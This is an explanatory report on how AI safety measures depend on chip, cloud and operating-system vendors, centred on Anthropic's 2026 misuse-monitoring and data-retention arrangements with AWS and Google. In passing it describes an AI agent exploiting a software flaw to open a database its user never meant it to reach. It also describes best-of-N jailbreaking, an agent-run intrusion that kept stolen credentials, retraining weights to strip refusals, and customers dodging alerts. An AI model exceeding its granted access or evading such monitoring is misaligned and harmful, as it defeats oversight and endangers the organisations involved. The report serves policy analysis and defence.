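# How AI safety measures depend on cooperation from platform and hardware vendors

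## What AI safety measures need from chip, cloud and operating-system vendors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, wants to find people who spread harmful work over many conversations, a pattern that can't be detected from any single exchange. Some of them may use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models. AWS doesn't give those companies access to the prompts, answers or logs.

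AI safety measures are steps that developers, regulators and others take to keep AI systems from causing harm. They include training a model to decline dangerous requests, screening customers, watching for misuse, proving which model ran on which machine, and checking where AI chips are. Few of these run wholly on equipment owned by whoever is responsible for them. Regulators usually own none of the equipment, and even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. An assistant on a phone runs on Apple's or Google's operating system.

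A vendor is a company that controls a layer others build on: a chip designer, a cloud provider, or the maker of a device or operating system. Vendors have privileged access, meaning they can read, change or block what other software does. They can share some of this access with a developer or a regulator, or keep it to themselves.

### From the chip up to the application

The lowest layer is the chip and its firmware, the low-level software that runs inside it. The designer signs the firmware cryptographically, and the chip will not start a version without a valid signature. The chip also holds its own secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the manufacturer fuses keys into the silicon of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Such a key and the built-in code that verifies signatures form a root of trust, on which later security checks depend. In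 one such check, attestation, the hardware signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, and a remote party compares the statement with values that the vendor publishes.

A chip designer could learn a lot about how customers use its chips. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power draw, though Ansari considers these counters weak evidence when an operator is dishonest, because engineers built them for debugging. The designer can also change a chip's behaviour after sale. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that some safety functions may need new firmware or drivers but no new silicon. Finally, the designer can restrict use, for example by making a chip drop to a fraction of its speed when a licence runs out. Intel has similarly sold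 processor features that customers pay to unlock.

The host machine consists of the server that holds the chips, its operating system, and the hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several customers. Whoever administers the host can ordinarily read the memory of anything that runs on it, including model weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Confidential computing limits this access by running a program in a hardware-protected area that the administrator cannot read, though the administrator can still switch the machine off.

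A cloud provider can learn how customers use its computers without reading their data. For billing and fraud detection, it already records which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they draw. Researchers have used such signals to train classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, Ansari reports, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A provider that offers models as a service, such as through Bedrock, also handles the prompts and answers, and can filter them, replace one model version with another, and suspend accounts.

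On a phone or personal computer, the operating system similarly controls which programs may read the screen, open files, use the microphone or press buttons inside another program. Its maker issues updates and, especially on phones, has a large say over which applications people can install. An application runs on top of the operating system and has access to what its user types into it and whatever the operating system lets through. Its developer can log, filter or refuse requests only inside that application.

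The owner of a lower layer of the computing stack can override everything above it but has little information about what the computation is for. A count of operations, for example, doesn't show whether a project is developing a vaccine or a weapon. An application developer can read a user's request in plain language but can't stop that user from making it elsewhere. Many safety measures therefore need information from one company and enforcement from another.

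### A dependency test

Three questions show whether a measure depends on a vendor:

1. Who holds the data or signal that the measure needs?
2. Who signs the code that may run there?
3. Who can revoke the permission?

If any part of an AI safety measure depends on a company other than the one responsible for it, the other company can end the measure or change what it does.

On Bedrock, AWS holds the prompts and answers and also controls the code. A developer delivers its model and software, and AWS copies them into accounts that only AWS staff operate, so a developer who wanted to add a monitoring program would have to ask AWS. Both companies play a part in revoking access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can set their accounts to store nothing, in which case AWS rejects their requests to any model that requires storage. Anthropic can attach conditions to its models, and it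 offers Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 only to customers who accept human review, but AWS runs the system that enforces this condition. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers that they had to let their data leave AWS's boundary and go to Anthropic. Under the current rules, customers must still accept review, but AWS does the reviewing itself and passes no content to Anthropic.

The same questions apply to a phone. Suppose a company sells a tool that watches what an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) does on the screen and stops it before a risky payment. The operating system holds the screen image, and its maker signs the system code that would have to pass the image to the tool. The user can revoke the tool's access in the settings, and the maker can revoke it for all users at once with an update. The tool may work in a demonstration and stop working months later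 without any fault in its own code, so the question about revocation deserves as much attention as the one about data.

### Which measures need a vendor

Developers can take some safety measures without a vendor's permission. The clearest example is training a model to refuse requests, since the developer owns the weights it is changing. But anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so a developer that relies on refusals must also keep the weights secret. If the developer runs the model on rented machines, keeping them secret involves the vendor.

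Other measures work without a vendor's cooperation, but less well. A developer can screen its direct customers, but a customer it rejects may go to another provider or split the work among several. An application can ask its user to confirm each action an agent takes, but it cannot enforce this on someone else's agent.

A last group of measures is impossible without a vendor. Only a chip's maker can equip it to sign a trustworthy statement about itself, so outsiders cannot build their own versions of attestation, location checks that rely on signed replies, or meters and off-switches inside the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranks permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model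 weights eighth. All three depend on vendors, and none was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products fit the recommendation on agent permissions, and it went through independent review for that reason.

The fullest ratings of how close each measure is to use come from two taxonomies by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. For the hardware paper, from April 2026, Ansari surveyed proposals published since 2022, merged those that overlapped into 20 mechanisms, and rated each by its most advanced publicly documented form. The possible ratings are deployable now, near-term (engineering work remains), requires research and development, and speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. Several mechanisms got more than one rating because a simple version exists but a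 secure one does not. In the summary, eight of the 20 mechanisms have at least one version rated deployable now. These are mostly forms of monitoring and administrative control, such as billing records, export controls and inspections.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) applied the scale to 20 mechanisms that act while a model is answering requests. The evidence was mainly product documentation from May 2026, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and Bedrock more briefly. The paper rated 15 mechanisms as deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative. A second rater scored seven of the 20, chosen at random, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 with larger disagreements weighted more heavily and 0.53 without weighting.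 Seven items are too few to establish much, and because both taxonomies share an author, a match between them is not independent confirmation.

"Deployable" also has different meanings in the two papers, although Ansari calls the scales identical. In the April paper, a safety measure needed only a working prototype. In the September paper, the underlying technology had to be in commercial production, but the complete measure did not. For example, a deployable rating for customer identity means that the big providers authenticate accounts and trace requests, but they may still not know who their customers really are.

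**Eleven AI safety measures, roughly from least to most dependent on a vendor, with Ansari's ratings**

| Measure | Layer | Vendor permission needed | Best substitute without it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Model weights | None | Not needed | In use; not rated |
| Filtering a model's answers | Application or cloud service | On a hosted model, the host runs the filter or lets the developer run it | Refusal training | Deployable against ordinary users; fails if someone retrains the model (September) |
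| Customer screening | Cloud service | Identity checks, ideally with records shared between clouds | The developer's checks on its direct customers | Account identity deployable (September); full screening near-term (April) |
| Age signals for applications | Operating system | The device maker passes on the user's age range | The application asks for or estimates age | Not rated |
| Limits on AI agents | Operating system | Control over access to screen, files and other programs | Confirmation steps and isolated work areas inside the application | Deployable in cloud services (September); personal devices not rated |
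| Spotting large training runs | Host and cloud service | Usage, power and network records | Developers' own reports; a site's electricity readings | Deployable with cooperative clouds; near-term against evasion (April) |
| Spotting misuse of a hosted model | Cloud service | Stored traffic, or review by the vendor | Filters that judge one exchange at a time | Request tracing deployable (September) |
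| Cutting off a customer or withdrawing a model | Cloud service | Suspension of accounts or removal of the model | Contract terms; refusal to supply later models | Deployable (both) |
| Protecting weights and proving what ran | Chip and host | Chip keys, published reference values, a cloud service that exposes them | Audits and on-site inspection | Near-term for models answering requests (September); requires research for regulatory-grade proof (April) |
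| Checking where a chip is | Chip firmware | Firmware that signs timed replies | Chip registries, customs data, inspection | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions require research (April) |
| Metering, licensing or disabling chips | Chip | New circuits or locked counters, and a licence system | Cloud billing records, export controls | Requires research (April) |

The two ratings for proving what ran differ mostly because they cover different tasks. The April rating was for convincing a regulator about the workload on AI chips. Training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the protected areas then available covered only one. The September rating was for running a model's answers inside a protected area, which can be done with parts already on sale. Google and AWS offered such areas as general infrastructure, and Nvidia offered them on its H100 and B200 chips, but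 none of the four providers in the survey made them available to customers who call a model. Ansari attributes this to vendors' product decisions, not missing technology. At least one such decision may be changing. OpenAI has begun early tests of "private inference", which would prevent it from reading customers' prompts even while processing them, Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (November 2026). If that spreads, developers will be less able to see misuse on their own services too.

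A deployable rating also depends on who the adversary is. Ansari scored the 20 mechanisms rated in September against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against a user with few resources, and three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, and 17 were plainly inadequate. The logs, filters and quotas are part of a commercial platform, which such a state does not use. Nearly all of the September ratings therefore describe what a regulator or developer can have if the company running the model cooperates.

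### Why vendors hesitate

Vendors depend on customers' trust, and many safety measures could weaken it. AWS advertises that Bedrock never shares customers' inputs and outputs with model providers, so a model developer that asks for those inputs is asking AWS to break its promise. Anthropic ended zero data retention (a service term under which nobody stores prompts and responses after processing) for its most capable models. Regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Letting one more company hold their data meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts. They objected to who would review the data, since many of them handle privileged legal papers or confidential financial information that only certain people, including some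 of their own staff, may see.

Chip buyers have a similar worry. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the problems that designers of any on-chip reporting function would have to solve include leaks of trade secrets and unauthorised access to data. Foreign governments also object on political grounds, because a chip that its designer can disable from abroad gives another country power over their infrastructure.

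Vendors also have legal reasons for caution. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests to a model is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unresolved whether privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows monitoring in the detail that enforcement needs. A cloud provider that starts reading prompts takes on that uncertainty. It may also face claims from customers it cuts off by mistake, or awkward questions about a crime it could have noticed. This creates an uncomfortable incentive not to monitor requests, since a vendor that never looks avoids some of these problems.

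The time needed to build an off-switch into chips is a bigger obstacle for vendors than the space it would take up. One published design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the circuits would have to grow once engineers add defences against physical attack, but even several times the area would be bearable. An estimate that Ansari cites is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A vendor would therefore be committing engineers now to a function that most customers did not ask for and that would become useful, if at all, in five and a half to eight years.

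A company that adopts a safety measure may lose customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic wrote that its own retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Metz reports. OpenAI kept offering zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. By November Anthropic had a system that keeps the 30-day record in the customer's own cloud storage and under the customer's keys. If a developer with one of the strongest models on the market had to make that concession, a cloud provider whose service is easier to replace will be even slower to act alone. Vendors may also compete with the companies that ask them for help. Google rents out computing power, designs chips, makes a phone operating system and sells its own AI models, so a rival developer has reason to hesitate before sharing its safety methods with Google, and Google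 has little reason to help quickly.

Vendors also have some reasons to cooperate, because certain safety features would serve their commercial interests. O'Gara and colleagues note that some Nvidia customers have breached its terms by linking large numbers of gaming chips to train AI. A chip that could report its use would help Nvidia keep the gaming and AI markets separate. If chips could also report their location reliably, governments might leave more countries open to chip sales.

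### Why so few firms hold each layer

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. It also estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and those designed by Google and Amazon much of the rest. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most phones and personal computers.

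The chip, cloud and operating-system markets have few major vendors, mostly because of the scale required. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A new AI chip takes years to design and then needs a factory that can make it. As of 2023, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced chips. New operating systems face a different barrier, because people choose a phone for its applications and developers write applications for the phones people already have.

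Because there are few vendors in a layer, a regulator can cover most of it with a handful of agreements, but a developer refused by one vendor has few alternatives. This concentration is not permanent. Ansari warns that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking, and that controls which take years to build could arrive after the leverage has gone. In cloud computing, the fastest-growing second-tier providers include neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. An agreement with only Amazon, Microsoft and Google would leave out 39% of the cloud market, including the neoclouds.

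## Monitoring misuse of a model sold through another company's cloud

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models changed the rules for monitoring misuse several times. The argument was over who keeps a record of customers' prompts and the model's answers, how long they keep it, and who may read it.

### Why checking each request is not enough

The simplest monitor is a filter that reads one prompt or answer, blocks it if it looks harmful, and stores nothing. It suits customers with zero data retention, and it works when a single request is enough to reveal misuse. An attacker can evade it with best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Because the filter keeps no record of earlier attempts, it can't treat the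 three-hundredth differently from the first, and it doesn't catch the one that succeeds.

Other attacks may never include an obviously harmful request. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed out tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Checking whether a password works is routine for a system administrator, and only the sequence of requests shows that somebody is breaking in. A thief with a company's access key is also hard to spot, because each request looks like the company's own. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, for example by exploiting a software flaw to open a database its user never meant it to access.

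To find these patterns, someone has to keep the requests long enough to compare them. Whoever keeps them decides how far back to look, which accounts to compare and what counts as suspicious. A developer without the logs depends on whatever the cloud provider is willing to search for. Even a cooperative provider has only its own traffic, so if an attacker splits the work between Amazon's cloud and Google's, each company has only part of the evidence.

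Anthropic settled on 30 days of storage. Help Net Security pointed out that the company argued it needed to compare requests over a meaningful period but never explained why that period should be 30 days. The company also did not disclose how many hours or days of traffic its software analyses at a time. A patient attacker could presumably spread requests over a longer time than either period.

### The June rule and the reaction to it

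According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, AWS did not share Bedrock prompts with any model maker until June 2026, and its promise not to share them had got the service through many customers' procurement and legal reviews.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is for approved partners. Both required 30-day data retention on every platform. On Bedrock, the two models accepted only one retention setting, `provider_data_share`, under which customers agreed to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Three days later Anthropic had AWS withdraw both models, citing a US export-control directive, but the retention rule remained after the suspension ended.

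AWS warned that customers' data would leave its boundary, but Anthropic wrote on its help page that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both could be true if the records were stored on AWS and Anthropic's software and staff read them there. By default, no Anthropic employees had access to the records. If Anthropic's automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

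These limits did not satisfy regulated customers. Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between companies and model makers. Access to the data made Anthropic a sub-processor, another company that handles a customer's data on its behalf. Customers would have to rewrite contracts and recheck the legal basis for each use. InfoQ collected a few reactions from Reddit, though these don't show how many customers stayed away. A German user called the rule a deal-breaker. Another user, who had health data, had signed the agreement US law requires for such data with AWS but not with Anthropic.

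Anthropic also lost an outside evaluation because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from September, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. It also describes how OpenAI put more pressure on Anthropic in August by reaffirming its offer of zero retention and previewing Private Safety Processing, which would search for patterns of misuse across requests and report back to OpenAI only a label for the type of activity.

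On 1 September Anthropic agreed to let customers store the 30-day record themselves, under a system announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers had helped design it, and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide had taken part in the discussions. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The system's public beta opened on 23 November.

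AWS had meanwhile taken over the reviewing on Bedrock. By 23 November, AWS described `provider_data_share` as a legacy setting and had replaced it with `aws_review`, which customers of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had to accept.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The system divides the work of monitoring among the customer, Anthropic's software and, on some platforms, the cloud provider. With all its options turned on, it goes through five steps:

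1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and creates an encryption key in that cloud's key service. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer with such a key can replace it, audit its use and remove Anthropic's access.
2. When a user sends a prompt, the usual real-time filters run. The system then writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, and the customer's own staff cannot read it directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).
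3. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for signs of stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and other serious misuse. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that it does occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the conversations.
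5. The security team reviews the conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. It has seven calendar days to respond, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

The sealed format may make the customer's review harder. If staff can't open the stored records directly, they presumably have to match the identifiers to their own applications' logs, and a company without such logs would have little evidence to review.

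Anthropic still calls this zero data retention because neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy. But the records exist for 30 days, and a program that Anthropic wrote has to decrypt and read them. Customers are relying on a promise that no employee will look at the records, and on software they can't inspect. As of September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its own design.

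The customer can also use its control of the key to stop the monitoring, since software can't scan records it can't decrypt. Anthropic has some leverage in return, because in *Covered Models* it reserves the right to withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its usage policy and real-time filters apply throughout.

The system covers requests through the Messages API, the main interface for programmers, but not all of Claude's functions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of 4 December, batch jobs and Anthropic's hosted agents will not run under the arrangement. The system also doesn't cover uploaded files or data from code that Claude runs on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic keeps both under its ordinary terms. Abdullahi reports that workspaces configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, are excluded too, so the system does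 not yet help some of the healthcare companies that objected in June.

The same documentation allows Anthropic to keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, even for customers with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Anthropic cannot read the flagged conversations. The clause may apply only to what the real-time filters catch, but the wording doesn't limit it to that, so customers should ask about it.

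### Who runs the monitoring on each platform

Which company handles a customer's data depends on where the customer buys Claude. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's instructions, for its own platform and for three services that run through other companies: Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. The cloud provider is the processor for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version. Within Amazon's cloud, therefore, Anthropic holds the standard 30-day record for customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS holds it for those who use Bedrock.

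Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, AWS runs the monitoring on Bedrock and Google runs it on the Google-managed service. Help Net Security reports that the whole data flow stays within the provider's environment. Metz says Anthropic receives an alert, but doesn't distinguish between platforms. If both accounts are right, AWS tells Anthropic at most that an alert occurred and a few details about it. Anthropic wrote the detector, but another company runs it on data Anthropic can't see, so Anthropic would have trouble noticing if it stopped working properly.

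For Bedrock customers who are not in the programme, AWS does all the monitoring after the real-time filters. It stores the traffic, analyses it and reviews what looks suspicious, and Anthropic has to trust it to do this well.

Microsoft Foundry did not yet support the new system when the beta opened. Under the rules Anthropic published in the summer, Foundry customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, Microsoft's unit for billing and access, so a customer with zero retention had to create a second subscription to use Fable.

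### How the terms differ between developers

The monitoring terms also depend on who made the model. The comparison below draws on the European site's version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS's separate retention page, and Google Cloud's terms. AWS sets no special terms for Google's models.

**Monitoring terms on Amazon's and Google's clouds, November 2026**

| Models and cloud | Source and date | What the cloud logs | How long | Human review | Opt-out |
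|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock, except four gpt-oss models | AWS, 4 November | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | None mentioned; automated analysis | Eligible customers can request zero retention |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS, 4 November | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS may review flagged traffic | Zero retention until 31 December for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
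| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, 23 November | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS may review any request | Zero retention for the same eligible customers, with no end date given |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Google Cloud, 23 November | Prompts under investigation after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff may review flagged prompts | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default |
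| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Google Cloud, 23 November | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Flagged prompts, only for customers on the standard online terms | A Master Agreement removes human review but not logging |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google Cloud | Google Cloud, 23 November | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google staff may review flagged prompts | Zero retention for some models, if the developer approves |

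Google Cloud logs all use of an OpenAI model, while AWS Bedrock keeps only what a classifier flags. An attack using harmless-looking requests would therefore leave a full record on Google Cloud and perhaps none on Bedrock, and such attacks are the main reason to keep logs. Google logs less for most of its own models than for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It stores prompts to these Google models only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it stores none for customers with a Master Agreement.

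Some of these terms contradict each other. On 4 November AWS limited human review of Fable traffic to what its classifiers flagged, but its page of 23 November allows review of any request. A line in Google's terms of 23 November requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic states that data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. The line names only the two models from June, so it may be left over from an earlier policy. Anyone who relies on such a page should save a dated copy and get the point confirmed in the contract.

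### Weighing the objections

AWS largely resolved the complaint about data leaving its boundary by taking over the review. Customers' prompts now stay with a company they had already approved, so customers don't need to add Anthropic as a sub-processor. But someone outside the customer's company may still read the prompts, which was a large part of what banks and law firms objected to.

The legal objection is harder to settle. Farris warned European customers about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. The law already applied to anything that AWS, also an American company, stored for its customers, but under zero retention there were no stored prompts to demand. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said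 that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it never had their data. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards creates 30 days of records in the customer's own account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a court could reach such records in a suit against the AI company.

Security teams complained instead that AWS gave them no notice. It introduced the sharing setting and the models together, and anyone with the right credentials could turn the setting on for a whole account with one command. AWS recorded that command in a different log from the rest of Bedrock's activity, one that many companies' security tools didn't monitor. AWS documented a way to block the change across an organisation, but Farris found that it did so only after the launch. These are fair criticisms of how AWS introduced the rule, and advance notice would have addressed them without weakening the monitoring.

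Anthropic's claim that requests need to be compared over time is well supported. OpenAI is building a system for the same purpose, even though it was selling zero retention and so had a commercial interest in denying the need. Anthropic had a weaker case for holding the records itself, and it dropped that requirement for eligible customers within three months. It also let these customers go without any retention from September until the new system was ready, which could be as late as the end of December on Bedrock. During those months, nobody could search their past traffic for the attacks that had justified the rule. Anthropic may have considered large, regulated companies unlikely to misuse its models, but these companies are also attractive targets for anyone who wants to steal an access key.

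### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Customers are good reviewers of misuse alerts when they are the victims. If someone has stolen a bank's access key, or an agent has exceeded its instructions, the bank's security staff want to know. They can also tell an authorised security test from a break-in more easily than an outsider could. Sending them the alert has little downside in these cases and may improve the review, provided they have enough people to handle the alerts.

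If the company's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible. They learn what type of harm the software detected and in which conversations, so they can change their wording or take the work to another provider. They can also claim the alert was a false alarm, and Anthropic has no text to check this claim against. Anthropic might notice that a customer never replies or keeps dismissing alerts of the same type, and could then cut the customer off. But it would be acting against a paying customer based on a classifier result it can't verify. Under the June rule, an approved reviewer could have read the conversation.

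Under Bedrock's standard terms, AWS staff can read suspicious traffic. The change removes this check for customers in the new programme. Neither Anthropic's staff nor AWS's can review these customers' content, so nobody outside the customer's company does.

When a company builds a product on Claude and sells it to others, its users may be the ones misusing the model, and the company has a commercial reason to believe their explanations. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem, because it limited the temporary zero-retention offer to customers' internal applications. It made exceptions for certain products on terms agreed with their makers.

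Anthropic also loses a way of learning about new attacks, because its staff don't read the stored conversations or train its classifiers on them. A technique the software doesn't recognise triggers no alert, and a customer who discovers it another way may prefer not to publicise it. Comparing activity across companies also becomes harder. An attacker who uses keys stolen from five firms leaves five sets of records, stored separately under different encryption keys, and Anthropic would have to connect them from the few details in each alert.

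A contract could reduce the problem of dishonest customers by letting an independent reviewer open conversations after repeated disputed alerts. The reviewer would follow the same confidentiality rules as the customer's staff. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on the conditions under which a person may open conversations, but Anthropic's announcement does not include those conditions. Without outside review, preventing misuse depends heavily on which customers Anthropic and its cloud partners accept and how well they vet them beforehand.

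## Screening customers and withdrawing models through cloud providers

People who train a model themselves, or download one and run it on rented chips, may never deal with a developer. But their cloud provider knows who pays for every machine it rents out, measures how much they use and can close their accounts. It may be the only outside company that knows a large training run is under way.

### Estimating a customer's work from its bill

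A provider can estimate the size of a training run from an invoice by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed the job achieves. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 32,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report runs above that level to the US government.

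Training stands out in power and network records because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers the public's questions is usually busier by day than by night. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that providers could probably use such records to learn the type of workload and how much computing it used.

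Heim and colleagues write that without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud provider can't verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test on it. The size of a computing job is also a poor guide to some dangers. Retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little computing compared with building the model, so the job looks like thousands of others in the billing records. A customer with a larger project can divide it among several accounts or clouds, though training slows down when distant chips have to keep exchanging results.

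The name on the account may not help either. It may belong to a reseller, a newly formed company, or a business that trains models for someone else.

### Clouds as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers help regulate AI in the way banks help control money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious transfers, and governments rely on them because no agency could watch every payment itself. Cloud providers would protect models and data from theft, keep high-level records of how much computing power each customer used, verify facts such as a customer's identity or the size of a training run, and cut off customers who broke the rules. A government could then compare a developer's own report with the provider's records. These duties would apply only to very large workloads, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars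 or more, so ordinary customers would notice little.

The comparison with banks works less well for the biggest developers, because some run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company cannot avoid them by using its own machines. But when Google trains a model on its own cloud, the provider's record comes from the developer itself, so auditors or inspectors would have to check it. Heim and colleagues also accept that customers will move their work to places with weaker rules unless many countries join the scheme.

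The proposal does not cover services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, although its authors think the same roles could help there. Screening the users of a finished model is therefore a separate task. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how little the companies involved knew about those users.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have put part of this into practice. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers, though Heim and colleagues wanted to include the largest of them.

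The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation did not necessarily end the proposal, because the identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who use American clouds. There is little sign of a general reporting duty since then, and a bill introduced in June 2026 would have much less purpose if providers already had to report. The Cloud Security Act, introduced by two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies needed "legal clarity" before they could make such reports.

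Customer screening has instead advanced through export controls on chips. Since January 2026, companies seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China have had to describe how the buyer screens its own customers and list intended remote users in certain countries (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). In November the government extended this approach to data centres around the world.

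### The rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they apparently could rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

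*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is meant to stop this. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them on after export, has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rвule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

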